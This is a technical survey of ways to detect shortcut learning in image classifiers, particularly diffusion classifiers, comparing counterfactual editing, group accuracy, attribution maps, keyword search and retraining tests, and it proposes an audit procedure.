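Adding noise to a real image and denoising it under the other label keeps more of the original than generating from pure noise. In *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) used this method to explain the decisions of diffusion classifiers. They used balanced selections of 20,404 chest X-rays from CheXpert, with either fluid around the lungs or no findings, and 10,212 photographs of skin lesions from ISIC, with or without melanoma.

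Two diffusion models trained from scratch and a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion classified the X-rays with 84.5% to 86.1% accuracy and the skin lesions with 90.4% to 94.8%. Seven discriminative networks scored 85.1% to 91.6% on the X-rays and 93.1% to 95.9% on the skin lesions, so the diffusion classifiers were competitive but usually somewhat worse.

Their classifier compares the labels' errors on each of 501 noise draws and picks the label that has the lower error more often, rather than averaging the errors. For such a classifier, an auditor should measure how much an edit changes the share of draws that favour each label, because a few draws with very large errors could move the average without changing the decision. Classifying one image took 3.72 seconds on a data-centre GPU, so scoring 1,000 photographs and one edit of each would take about two hours.

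Favero and colleagues made counterfactuals (pictures of how the same case might look under the other label) by adding noise, up to 50% of the full range for X-rays and 30% for skin lesions, and then denoising with the "healthy" label. In their examples, the signs of fluid in the lungs faded and the melanoma changed colour and intensity. These examples show disease disappearing, and they don't report finding a shortcut this way, although they write that such pictures make it possible to identify shortcut learning. They also don't change a suspected shortcut by itself and measure the effect on the decision.

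An audit would need to change two of their settings, the guidance weight and the amount of noise. They used a guidance weight of 7.5, while their classifier uses no guidance. The amount of noise limits which attributes can change. In the experiments on face generators described earlier, gender responded to interventions at 50% to 60% of the maximum step number. Noising a man's face to 30% might therefore leave his gender unchanged under either label, even if the classifier relied heavily on gender. More noise would let his gender change, but it would also let his pose and background change.

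### Editing one attribute with a separate model

A separate editing model can change the suspected attribute instead of the label. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for CelebA in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, using InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows instructions such as "turn the man into a woman". They edited 720 test photographs, balanced by sex and hair colour. Five people then judged whether each edit had changed the right features and kept the rest, and only 230 pairs passed.

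An ordinary discriminative network changed its hair-colour decision on 10.26% of these pairs. Jung and colleagues also edited hair length in 160 photographs by painting strokes of hair or background colour and using a diffusion model to make them realistic, which flipped 15.27% of decisions. With so few photographs, the difference between the two rates could be chance. Longer blond hair also adds more blond to the picture, so some of the flips may reflect the core feature.

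After a network was trained to give the same output for a photograph and its sex-edited version, sex edits flipped only 2.53% of its decisions, but hair-length edits flipped 20.37%. Among people with the same true hair colour, the largest difference between how the network classified men and women rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points. The network had apparently shifted to another feature correlated with sex. Testing only sex edits would have made it look almost free of the shortcut, so attributes that are correlated in the training data need separate edits.

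*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of edit into a general test for shortcuts. Its editor, FastDiME, adds some noise to a real image, then denoises it while a small classifier steers it towards having or lacking the shortcut, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. FastDiME also calculates a mask as it runs, which restricts the changes to a small region. It edited 1,000 CelebA faces in 46 minutes, compared with more than 12 hours for DiME, the method it builds on.

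To check that the test detects real shortcuts, they trained discriminative networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples had the shortcut. The 50% set was balanced, so the shortcut carried no information about the label. They then edited the shortcut in a balanced test set and measured how much each network's confidence changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column below, from their separate test of the edits, gives the average change in the steering classifier's confidence that the shortcut was present.

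| Label and shortcut | Change in shortcut confidence | 100% set | 75% set | 50% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker (CheXpert) | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain (NIH X-rays) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler marks (ISIC) | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile (CelebA) | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Within each row, confidence changes more when the training data contain a stronger shortcut, which is good evidence that the test works. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because the two datasets with the weakest edits also have the smallest changes in confidence. The chest drains may look harmless partly because the editor didn't fully remove or add them. A small change in confidence is evidence against a shortcut only if the edit clearly changed the attribute.

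The last column shows a second problem, which is that confidence moved by up to 0.14 even when the shortcut was useless for predicting the label. This figure is an average of absolute differences, so random disturbances from editing add up instead of cancelling. The signed average of $R$ separates the cases much better, which is a good reason to report it. Removing the pacemaker lowered confidence in an enlarged heart by 0.40 after training on the 100% set and by 0.14 after training on the 75% set, but raised it by 0.01 after training on the 50% set.

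In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminative network to recognize Parkinson's disease in brain scans of 835 people from nine sites. They then used a causal generative model to remove an attribute from the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, rather than from the image. They measured AUROC, the chance that the network gives a random patient a higher score than a random healthy person. Removing information about the site lowered it from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing information about sex changed it by only 0.004.

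They conclude that the network used the site as a shortcut and did not use sex. The evidence that it used the site is stronger than the evidence that it did not use sex, because an attribute can change individual decisions without affecting overall performance if it helps about as often as it hurts. The method doesn't transfer directly to a diffusion classifier, which decides by comparing errors over many noisy copies of the image and has no single layer of activations feeding that decision.

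*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a program that can automate much of this work. Among other experiments, it edits one aspect of a real image following a written instruction and records the change in the classifier's score. An auditor could give it candidate attributes from the captions of generated samples.

### Removing what does not define the class

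The opposite approach is to make canonical samples, which keep the features that define the class and as little else as possible. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the tench, a fish that often appears in ImageNet photographs with the angler who caught it. The paper's method turns such a photograph into a picture of the fish without the angler.

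It first runs the sampler backwards from the photograph to an intermediate noise level, giving a noisy image $x_t$. It then looks for the directions in which a small change to $x_t$ most alters the network's internal features while the label stays fixed. Xu and colleagues assume that these directions change the appearance of the picture but not its class. If the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ strongest directions, the method removes them with

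$$\tilde x_t=(I-V_kV_k^{\top})\,x_t$$

and denoises the result under the same label.

Xu and colleagues used the canonical samples and the network's internal features to train a separate discriminative classifier. On ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds, it reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for ordinary training. A version trained with guided samples instead reached 82.6%, so removing the directions accounts for about one point of the 2.5-point gain.

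An auditor could score a photograph and its canonical version to see how much the classifier depends on everything the method removes. But the two images would differ in many attributes at once, and the method may leave the most important shortcut in place. It removes features that vary under a fixed label, and gender varies little under "blond" because 94% of the faces are women, so a canonical blond face could still be a woman's. The method also sometimes uses a poor noise level or number of directions, which leaves visible artefacts, and finding the directions takes a lot of computation.

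### Edits that also change the core feature

The most serious error in this test is an edit that changes hair colour along with gender. An editor trained on photographs in which women are blond more often than men may lighten the hair when it turns a man into a woman. A higher score for "blond" would then be correct, but the auditor would count it as reliance on gender. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that removing a shortcut from a medical image might likewise remove signs of the disease. To limit this risk, they trained the steering classifier for the medical images only on patients with the disease, so that it couldn't learn to associate the shortcut with being ill.

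Human checks reduce the risk, but perhaps not by enough. A second group of five people checked Jung and colleagues' 230 pairs and found that blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in 95.98% of cases on average. If all the changes were to blond hair, they would affect about 12% of the pairs, which is more than the 10.26% of decisions that flipped. The changes were probably more evenly spread, but the figure for hair colour matters far more to this audit than the average.

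A control edit can show how much of the movement comes from the hair. The auditor recolours the hair in the edited picture to match the original photograph and scores the picture again. In the invented example, suppose this lowers the lead of the woman's picture from +1.4 to −0.2, so the decision no longer flips. Gender then accounts for $-0.2-(-0.7)=0.5$ of the original 2.1 movement, and lighter hair accounts for the other 1.6. A second control lightens the man's hair and leaves his face alone, which should move his lead by about 1.6 unless the effects of hair and gender depend on each other.

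The auditor also needs a control edit that should change nothing, such as asking the editor to turn a man into a man, because editing itself may shift the score. In Weng and colleagues' CelebA results, removing a smile lowered the score of the network trained on the balanced set by 0.09, and adding one lowered it by 0.04. A real effect of smiling would normally move the score in opposite directions, so editing itself probably lowered it. Comparing the edited picture with the output of the control edit, instead of with the original photograph, would remove much of this effect.

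Xing and colleagues check edits in three ways. An edit that asks for no change should return the same image, an edit followed by its reverse should restore the original, and a requested change should affect its target and leave other attributes alone. The third requirement is hard to meet. When they changed the direction of the beam in chest X-rays, separate classifiers recognized the new direction in 99.6% of the images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but the original fluid status in only 72.6%. Three earlier methods scored between 70.6% and 76.2% on fluid status. Some of these failures are probably classifier errors, so an auditor should compare such figures with the classifier's accuracy on unedited images.

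According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), counterfactuals should be realistic, not too subtle, and ideally different from the original in only one concept. These requirements can conflict. A man's face with lipstick and no beard may differ less from the original than a complete transformation would, but it may also look unlike anything in the training data.

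Discarding bad edits also introduces bias. In CelebA, 80% of Jung and colleagues' edits to photographs of men failed the human check, compared with 57% for women, so about two thirds of the surviving pairs started from a woman's photograph. The men who remain may also be unusual, for example because they had no beard to remove. The auditor should report how many edits failed in each group and give the change in score separately for each direction of edit.

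Some shortcuts can be changed without a generative editor. A program can paste a blue square onto a face or erase it exactly, and Waterbirds was made by placing birds on different backgrounds. Gender is much harder to change because it shows in many parts of the face.

### When the classifier is also the generator

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to using a separate generator to make counterfactuals because this explains one black box with another. If the classifier's decision changes when the image is edited, the cause could be the classifier's rule, the generator's learned model of realistic images, or an artefact of the search for an edit.

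Their alternative, which uses no generator, starts with an image that the classifier calls healthy. It finds the most similar image that the classifier calls diseased, and a small set of pixels that is enough to produce that label. It then shifts pixels in one region of the healthy image towards those values until the label changes. With complete explanations (pixel sets that are both sufficient and necessary), the method succeeded on 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin photographs, within set limits on how much the image could change. The diffusion method they compared it with needed larger changes and sometimes replaced the original with what looked like a different sample.

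This method is useful for finding the smallest change that flips a decision. It doesn't test a named attribute, and Kelly and colleagues don't require the result to look plausible. That could be a problem for a generative classifier, because unrealistic pixels can make the image improbable under both labels. The network has had little training on such images, so the difference between its errors under the two labels may be a poor guide to how it classifies real ones.

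Their objection applies only partly to the reliance formula. The classifier scores the edited image, so the change in score is correct for that image however it was made. The remaining uncertainty is about which attributes the editor changed, and the control edits address that.

Using the classifier's own network as the editor removes the second model but creates a different problem. If the network partly noises a photograph of a dark-haired man and denoises it as "blond", it produces a picture that it treats as probable under "blond". The label would then almost certainly flip to "blond" when the network scores the picture, whether or not the new face is a woman's. Stable Diffusion's much better accuracy on its own images, described earlier, suggests the same problem.

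*Mediffusion* (Kaleta, Skierś and colleagues, 2024) shows that an outside check is still useful when one model both generates and classifies images. It combines a diffusion model with a classifier that shares part of the same network, although that classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$ and so isn't generative in the sense used here. Kaleta and colleagues tested its edits with a separately trained X-ray classifier. Removing signs of fluid around the lungs lowered this classifier's score for fluid from 0.77 to 0.16 and moved its scores for other diseases by 0.13 on average. Removing signs of infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, lowered the target score by only 0.26 and moved the others by 0.14, so that edit was much less specific.

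For a diffusion classifier trained on CelebA, it is safer to use the classifier's own network to find attributes that change with the label, and a separate editor to change them one at a time. The edited photograph still has to pass through the classifier's encoder, which may discard or distort small details. Before testing something as small as an earring, an auditor should encode and decode the picture to check that the earring is preserved.

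## How sampling compares with other ways of finding shortcuts

An auditor who already suspects that the classifier relies on gender and has photographs of blond men can test it on them without generating any faces. Scoring the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set takes 36,000 passes through Li and colleagues' network, whereas generating 1,000 faces at 50 steps takes 50,000. Sampling is more useful when nobody knows what the shortcut might be, or when there are too few minority examples to test. Other methods address the same problems but differ in what they require and how much they reveal about the classifier's decisions.

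### Accuracy on labelled groups

Worst-group accuracy measures harm directly, because it counts mistakes on real photographs, and it works for any classifier. But someone has to name the shortcut, tag it in the test images and collect enough minority examples for a precise estimate. If a classifier labels 70% of the 180 blond men correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 77%.

Ordinary test accuracy can't replace sampling. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out, test images often contain the same correlation as the training images, so a classifier that uses the shortcut still scores well. In X-ray experiments by Weng and colleagues, a network trained with a pacemaker in every case of an enlarged heart had an AUROC of 0.98 on test images with the same correlation but 0.58 on balanced ones, where guessing would give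 0.5. A network trained on balanced data scored 0.72 and 0.73, respectively.

Weng and colleagues warn that such a drop doesn't identify the shortcut. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to have text markers, the network could have used either. Blond men in CelebA probably have shorter hair than blond women, so a low score for blond men could come from hair length rather than the face. Group accuracy is the best basis for deciding whether to deploy a classifier, but finding the cause of a drop takes other tests.

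### Images with conflicting cues

Some test images deliberately set two cues against each other, such as a picture with the outline of a dog and the surface texture of a clock. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used such images to compare people, discriminative networks and classifiers built from text-to-image generators. They measured shape bias:

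$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of decisions that match the shape and the texture. The measure excludes images for which the classifier chose neither. People averaged 96% on this measure. The last column below gives accuracy over 17 sets of distorted or stylized images.

| Classifier | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy (%) |
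|---|---|---|
| Imagen (diffusion) | 99 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93 | 69 |
| Parti (autoregressive) | 92 | 58 |
| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative network | 87 | 80 |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80 | 55 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57 | 71 |
| ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network | 21 | 56 |
| ResNet-50 trained with diffusion noise | 57 | 57 |
| The same, with noise at test time too | 78 | 43 |

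Diffusion noise may be a simpler, partial explanation for the results in the top rows, which in 2024 looked like good evidence that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. In the bottom rows, adding this noise to the training images raised an ordinary network's shape bias from 21% to 57% without any generative training, perhaps because noise obscures fine texture before it obscures outlines. Shape bias is also a poor guide to robustness, since using more prompts lowered CLIP's shape bias by 23 points and raised its accuracy by 16.

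None of this carries over to a classifier trained on CelebA, because Imagen and Stable Diffusion learned from huge collections of captioned pictures. A preference for shape over texture is also unrelated to whether a classifier uses gender. Conflicting images are most useful when an auditor can name both cues and combine them freely, as with the birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. Making such images of faces involves the same problem as editing them.

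### Attribution maps

An attribution map marks how much each part of an image influenced the classifier's score. It needs no labels, and an auditor might hope to use it to find a shortcut nobody had suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the images of one class.

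To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to clean images that the network had placed in other classes. They called a network "spurious" only if more than 85% of those images moved to the class that went with the signal, and "normal" only if fewer than 10% did. So even in this study of maps, they confirmed that a network used the shortcut by editing images and scoring them again.

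They then compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the shortcut, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For the hospital tag and the simplest kind of map, the results were:

| Task | Map from spurious network | Map from normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

On the dog photographs, the map highlighted the tag more accurately for the network that ignored the tag than for the other network, so an auditor who relied on these maps could have rejected the wrong one.

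If the test image doesn't contain the shortcut, the map can't highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on clean images and concluded that the maps gave no warning. Their results support this only weakly, because the maps did differ. Maps of the same kind had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 across the two networks. But maps from two normal networks might differ as much, and an auditor who has only one network can't make this comparison.

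The user study is more convincing. Two hundred people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among those who hadn't heard about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a spurious network was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. Even among people who knew about the possible shortcuts, the median was 2 only in the group that saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a user-defined concept.

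*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued in reply that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposed a common way to compare explanation methods. A more recent experiment supports Adebayo and colleagues' main concern. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network trained on sheep and cows learned to depend on an artificial patch, then misclassified many sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM, a widely used kind of map, highlighted the sheep. The patch that caused the errors was in the training images, so the paper traces a decision back to the regions of those images that influenced it.

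Other recent work combines many maps instead of inspecting them one by one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the influence of each kind of object or region, which revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, calculate correlations over a whole dataset to locate regions linked to a known attribute such as sex. They point out that a network can recognize a patient's sex from an X-ray when people can't. Inspecting generated X-rays by eye would miss such a shortcut.

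*Hide and Seek* (2026) attributes decisions to named concepts rather than pixels. As the researchers strengthened an artificial shortcut, the networks' accuracy on clean images fell, and the average attribution to 26 real CelebA concepts fell with it ($r=0.85$). This is good evidence that the attributions follow what the network uses. But the drop in attribution doesn't show what replaced the real concepts, and detecting it requires comparing several networks.

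A diffusion classifier already computes an error for every cell of the image under each label, so a simple map of the differences between labels takes almost no extra computation. Such a map is easy to misread because the network predicts the noise in the hair partly from the rest of the face, so a large difference over the hair could come from the man's jaw. Even a correct map couldn't separate hair colour from hair length. Maps are a reasonable choice when the suspected shortcut occupies its own part of the image, like a hospital tag. The auditor can then erase it and score the image again.

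### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, changed the training instead. They took a network that made diagnoses from chest X-rays and added a second output that predicted the patient's age from the same internal features. Depending on a setting, training pushed those features to carry more or less information about age. They trained 125 networks, using 25 settings with five random seeds each.

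For each network, they measured how well its features predicted age and how much its error rates varied with age. If the error rates vary more in networks that encode more about age, the training procedure has produced a shortcut. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the error in predicting age and the variation in error rates was −0.224. It is negative because a larger error in predicting age means the features contain less information about age. The correlation became −0.668 when they strengthened the link between age and disease in the training data, and it was not significant when they removed the link.

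These experiments also show that checking whether a network encodes an attribute isn't enough to tell whether it uses that attribute as a shortcut. Among networks whose features predicted age about equally well, performance varied with age by an average of 1.6% per decade in those trained on balanced data and 47% per decade in those trained on biased data.

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between encoding and reliance in *SHORTKIT-ML*. Ten of the 13 detectors they ran on image features from CelebA flagged the link between blond hair and gender. Three of those 10 also flagged every artificial dataset without a shortcut, which leaves 7 useful alarms. Those alarms show that the features encode the link, but not that a hair-colour classifier relies on it.

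Brown and colleagues also examined a skin-disease classifier that did much worse at recognizing acne in older patients. Acne is strongly linked to age and the network encoded age well, yet the correlation was −0.177 and not significant ($p=0.07$). They conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, and suggest other explanations, such as acne looking different in older people or poorer labels. However, each correlation is based on at most 125 networks, so the difference between −0.177 here and −0.224 for the X-rays could easily be chance.

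The test needs attribute labels and a lot of computation. Training 125 versions of Li and colleagues' CelebA classifier, at three days each, would take more than a year on one graphics processor. The auditor would also have to redesign the intervention for a diffusion classifier, which has no single layer that determines the class. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds that such tests give little guidance on how to reduce a shortcut. They suit a developer who can retrain a discriminative network and suspects it relies on an attribute, such as age, that may also be medically relevant. The result describes the training procedure, so an auditor judging one finished model needs a different test.

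### Searching the errors for keywords and concepts

If nobody has named the shortcut, the classifier's mistakes are an obvious place to look. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, automated this with a method called B2T ("bias to text"). A captioning model describes the misclassified images of one class, and a program extracts the common keywords. CLIP then scores each keyword $a$:

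$$s(a)=\text{sim}(a,\text{wrong})-\text{sim}(a,\text{correct})$$

where sim is the average similarity between the keyword and the images that the classifier got wrong or right. For a discriminative CelebA classifier, the keywords for the "blond" class included "man". For Waterbirds they included "forest" and "ocean", and also "bamboo", which is more specific than the dataset's own tag of "land".

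The subtraction matters because the shortcut may account for only a minority of the errors. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 30% of the 180 blond men in the test set and 10% of the roughly 2,500 blond women. Men are then 18% of the people it gets wrong but 5% of the people it gets right, so "man" still stands out.

To show that the score works, Kim, Mo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This evidence is nearly circular, because both quantities compare the same CLIP similarities between correct and incorrect images. Retraining gives better evidence. *Diffusing DeBias* reports that sorting the Waterbirds training images into groups with B2T's keywords gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.7%, compared with 91.4% for the true group labels.

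The 90.7% is close to the 90.8% reached with groups derived from generated samples, so neither source had a clear advantage in this indirect comparison.

B2T fails when the validation images contain no exceptions to the shortcut. In the version of BFFHQ used in *Diffusing DeBias*, all 1,000 validation images follow the usual link between age and gender, so a classifier's errors on them can't reveal that it relies on this link. The training set contains about 96 exceptions among 19,200 images, but *Diffusing DeBias* reports that networks tend to memorize such examples within a few epochs and then classify them correctly. Generated samples would still show mostly young women and old men, which makes this the clearest case for sampling over an error search. When the validation set includes exceptions, B2T can link a keyword to actual mistakes, which samples can't do.

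*GH-ESD* (2025), a newer method, has a language model guess where a vision model might fail, uses a vision-language model to find matching cases, and keeps only the guesses that pass a statistical test on the errors. Its benchmark covers finding and outlining objects, so its value for classifiers is less certain.

Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a small number of active features that people can often name. *ConceptScope* (2025) applies one to a general-purpose vision model and sorts the features of a dataset into those that define a class, those that give context and those that suggest bias. It recovered the known link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds and found unlabelled biases in ImageNet. The method finds candidate shortcuts in the training photographs but does not examine the classifier.

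Applying a sparse autoencoder to the classifier itself can also leave it unclear which features the classifier relies on. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), blurring the image regions linked to selected features weakened an aircraft classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features inside the network had much smaller effects and changed none of its final predictions. A feature with a clear name can therefore correspond to the right part of an image even if the decision doesn't depend on that feature.

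### Images optimized by a separate generator

Discriminative classifiers can't generate images, so *DiG-IN*, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, uses Stable Diffusion to generate them. It uses a deterministic sampler and gradually adjusts the starting noise and the encoded prompts to increase a quantity calculated from a classifier. For example, increasing one classifier's confidence minus another's produces images on which the two disagree.

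For the class "steel arch bridge", this search produced stone bridges that CLIP labelled as steel with almost complete confidence. Augustin and colleagues then looked for the same error in real photographs and found that CLIP made it on 7 of the 50 viaduct images in ImageNet's validation set.

They also changed the backgrounds of real photographs by raising or lowering the activity of one internal unit at a time. Lowering a unit linked to sand removed the beach from a picture of a fiddler crab, and the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04. The crab itself hardly changed, so this is strong evidence that the network relied on the beach in that photograph.

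This search can uncover rare failures that ordinary samples would almost never show. But because it looks for extremes, the rates of attributes in its pictures would be meaningless. It also can't find failures in images that Stable Diffusion can't generate, which makes it a doubtful choice for tissue slides. The method suits discriminative classifiers of everyday photographs. But with a diffusion classifier, every adjustment would require calculating gradients through the generator and 200 more passes for the score.

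An auditor of a discriminative classifier could instead train a diffusion model on the same data and sample from it. *Diffusing DeBias* reports that this took about 14 hours on one graphics processor for BFFHQ, at only 64 × 64 pixels. The samples would show which shortcuts the data offer but not which ones the classifier uses, because the classifier plays no part in generating them.

### The methods side by side

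| Method | Labels needed | Finds unnamed shortcuts? | Evidence about decisions | Cost | Suitable classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the classifier | Class labels, for training | Yes, if people or a captioner can see them | Weak | Low | Generative |
| Editing and scoring again | Often attribute labels, for the editor | No | Strong if only one attribute changes | Moderate | Any |
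| Worst-group accuracy | Class and shortcut | No | Strong on harm, weak on cause | Low once the images exist | Any |
| Conflicting cues | Both cues | No | Strong for those two cues | Depends on making the images | Any |
| Attribution maps | None for basic maps | Sometimes | Weak | Low for one image | Mostly discriminative |
| Varying the encoding | Class and attribute | No | Strong on the training procedure | Very high | Discriminative, with retraining |
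| Keyword search over errors | Class | Yes, if exceptions cause errors | Moderate | Low | Any |
| Separate generator | None | Yes, if the generator can draw them | Strong for the generated image | High | Discriminative |

### An order of work for a diffusion classifier

No row of the table combines a search for unnamed shortcuts with strong evidence about decisions on real photographs. An auditor with a trained diffusion classifier therefore has to combine methods, and it makes sense to begin with the cheap searches:

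1. Sample from the checkpoint that will go into use, look through the grids and caption the images. Run a keyword search over the validation errors as well, since it can turn up shortcuts that the samples miss. Write down every candidate.
2. Count the candidates in a fresh set of samples and in the training photographs. Use the gaps to decide which candidates to test first, but don't drop one because its gap is small.
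3. Edit one candidate at a time in real photographs, with the control edits, and score both versions.
4. Confirm the result on real minority examples that played no part in the earlier steps.

Before making edits, the auditor can screen the candidates on real images. *UNMASK* does the same kind of screening for text classifiers, using examples that contain a suspected cue but have the opposite label from the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier gives these examples the usual label more often than comparable examples without the cue, the candidate goes on to the editing stage.

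For gender, the auditor would check whether the classifier calls blond men "non-blond" more often than it does blond women. *UNMASK* runs its test on training data, but validation photographs are safer because the model may have memorized the few exceptions it trained on. *UNMASK* also discards every candidate that fails the test, which would be too strict when there are few exceptions. With 180 blond men, 2,500 blond women and an error rate near 10%, a difference of less than about 4 points wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level.

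The final step may require new photographs. If the classifier is about 70% accurate on blond men, it takes roughly 320 photographs of them to bring the margin of error down to 5 points. These should come from the setting where the classifier will be used, because another part of CelebA would reflect the same choices in collecting and labeling images. If the auditor can't find enough photographs, the audit has to stop at the edits, and the auditor should report that the size of the harm is unknown.

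### When two methods disagree

Taking a vote among the methods can mislead, because three detectors in Cajas and colleagues' tests flagged a shortcut every time and would always have added three votes for one. Detectors can also differ in what they miss. In the same study's X-ray data, simple linear tests recovered the patient's sex but not race, while other detectors flagged both.

It is better to check each method on cases with a known answer before trying to explain its results. Recolouring the hair should change the score of any working hair-colour classifier, and the no-change control edit should leave the score almost the same. Randomly dividing the test photographs into two groups should produce no difference in accuracy beyond chance. The auditor can set aside a method that fails any of these checks.

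If the methods pass, the auditor should next check whether they measure the same thing. Suppose men are much rarer in the "blond" samples, but editing gender hardly changes the score. Gender, like the pale eyebrows in the earlier example, may add nothing to the other evidence, or the edits may have been too weak. If an independent labeller confirms that the edits changed the faces' gender, the auditor should use the edit results to judge whether gender affects the decision, and treat the gap as a fact about what the model generates. The edit results also take priority on this question when they show a change in score but the samples show no gap.

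Edits can also reveal that a classifier relies on gender when it is as accurate for blond men as for blond women on the test set. Both results may be right, because clearly visible blond hair can outweigh gender. The auditor should then test the classifier on photographs where hats, shadows or poor lighting make the hair harder to see. Until it does well on those, the reliance is a risk worth reporting, even though it has caused no measured harm.

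The opposite result, where accuracy on blond men is poor but gender edits have little effect, resembles the acne case. The harm is real even though the suspected cause was wrong, so the auditor shouldn't dismiss it. Hair length is the next attribute to edit, and captions of the misclassified men may suggest others. Someone should also look at the photographs, because some of the men tagged "blond" may have hair that most people would call brown.

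If the conflict remains after all this, results on real photographs should determine whether the classifier is fit to use, and results on clean edits should determine what to try to fix.
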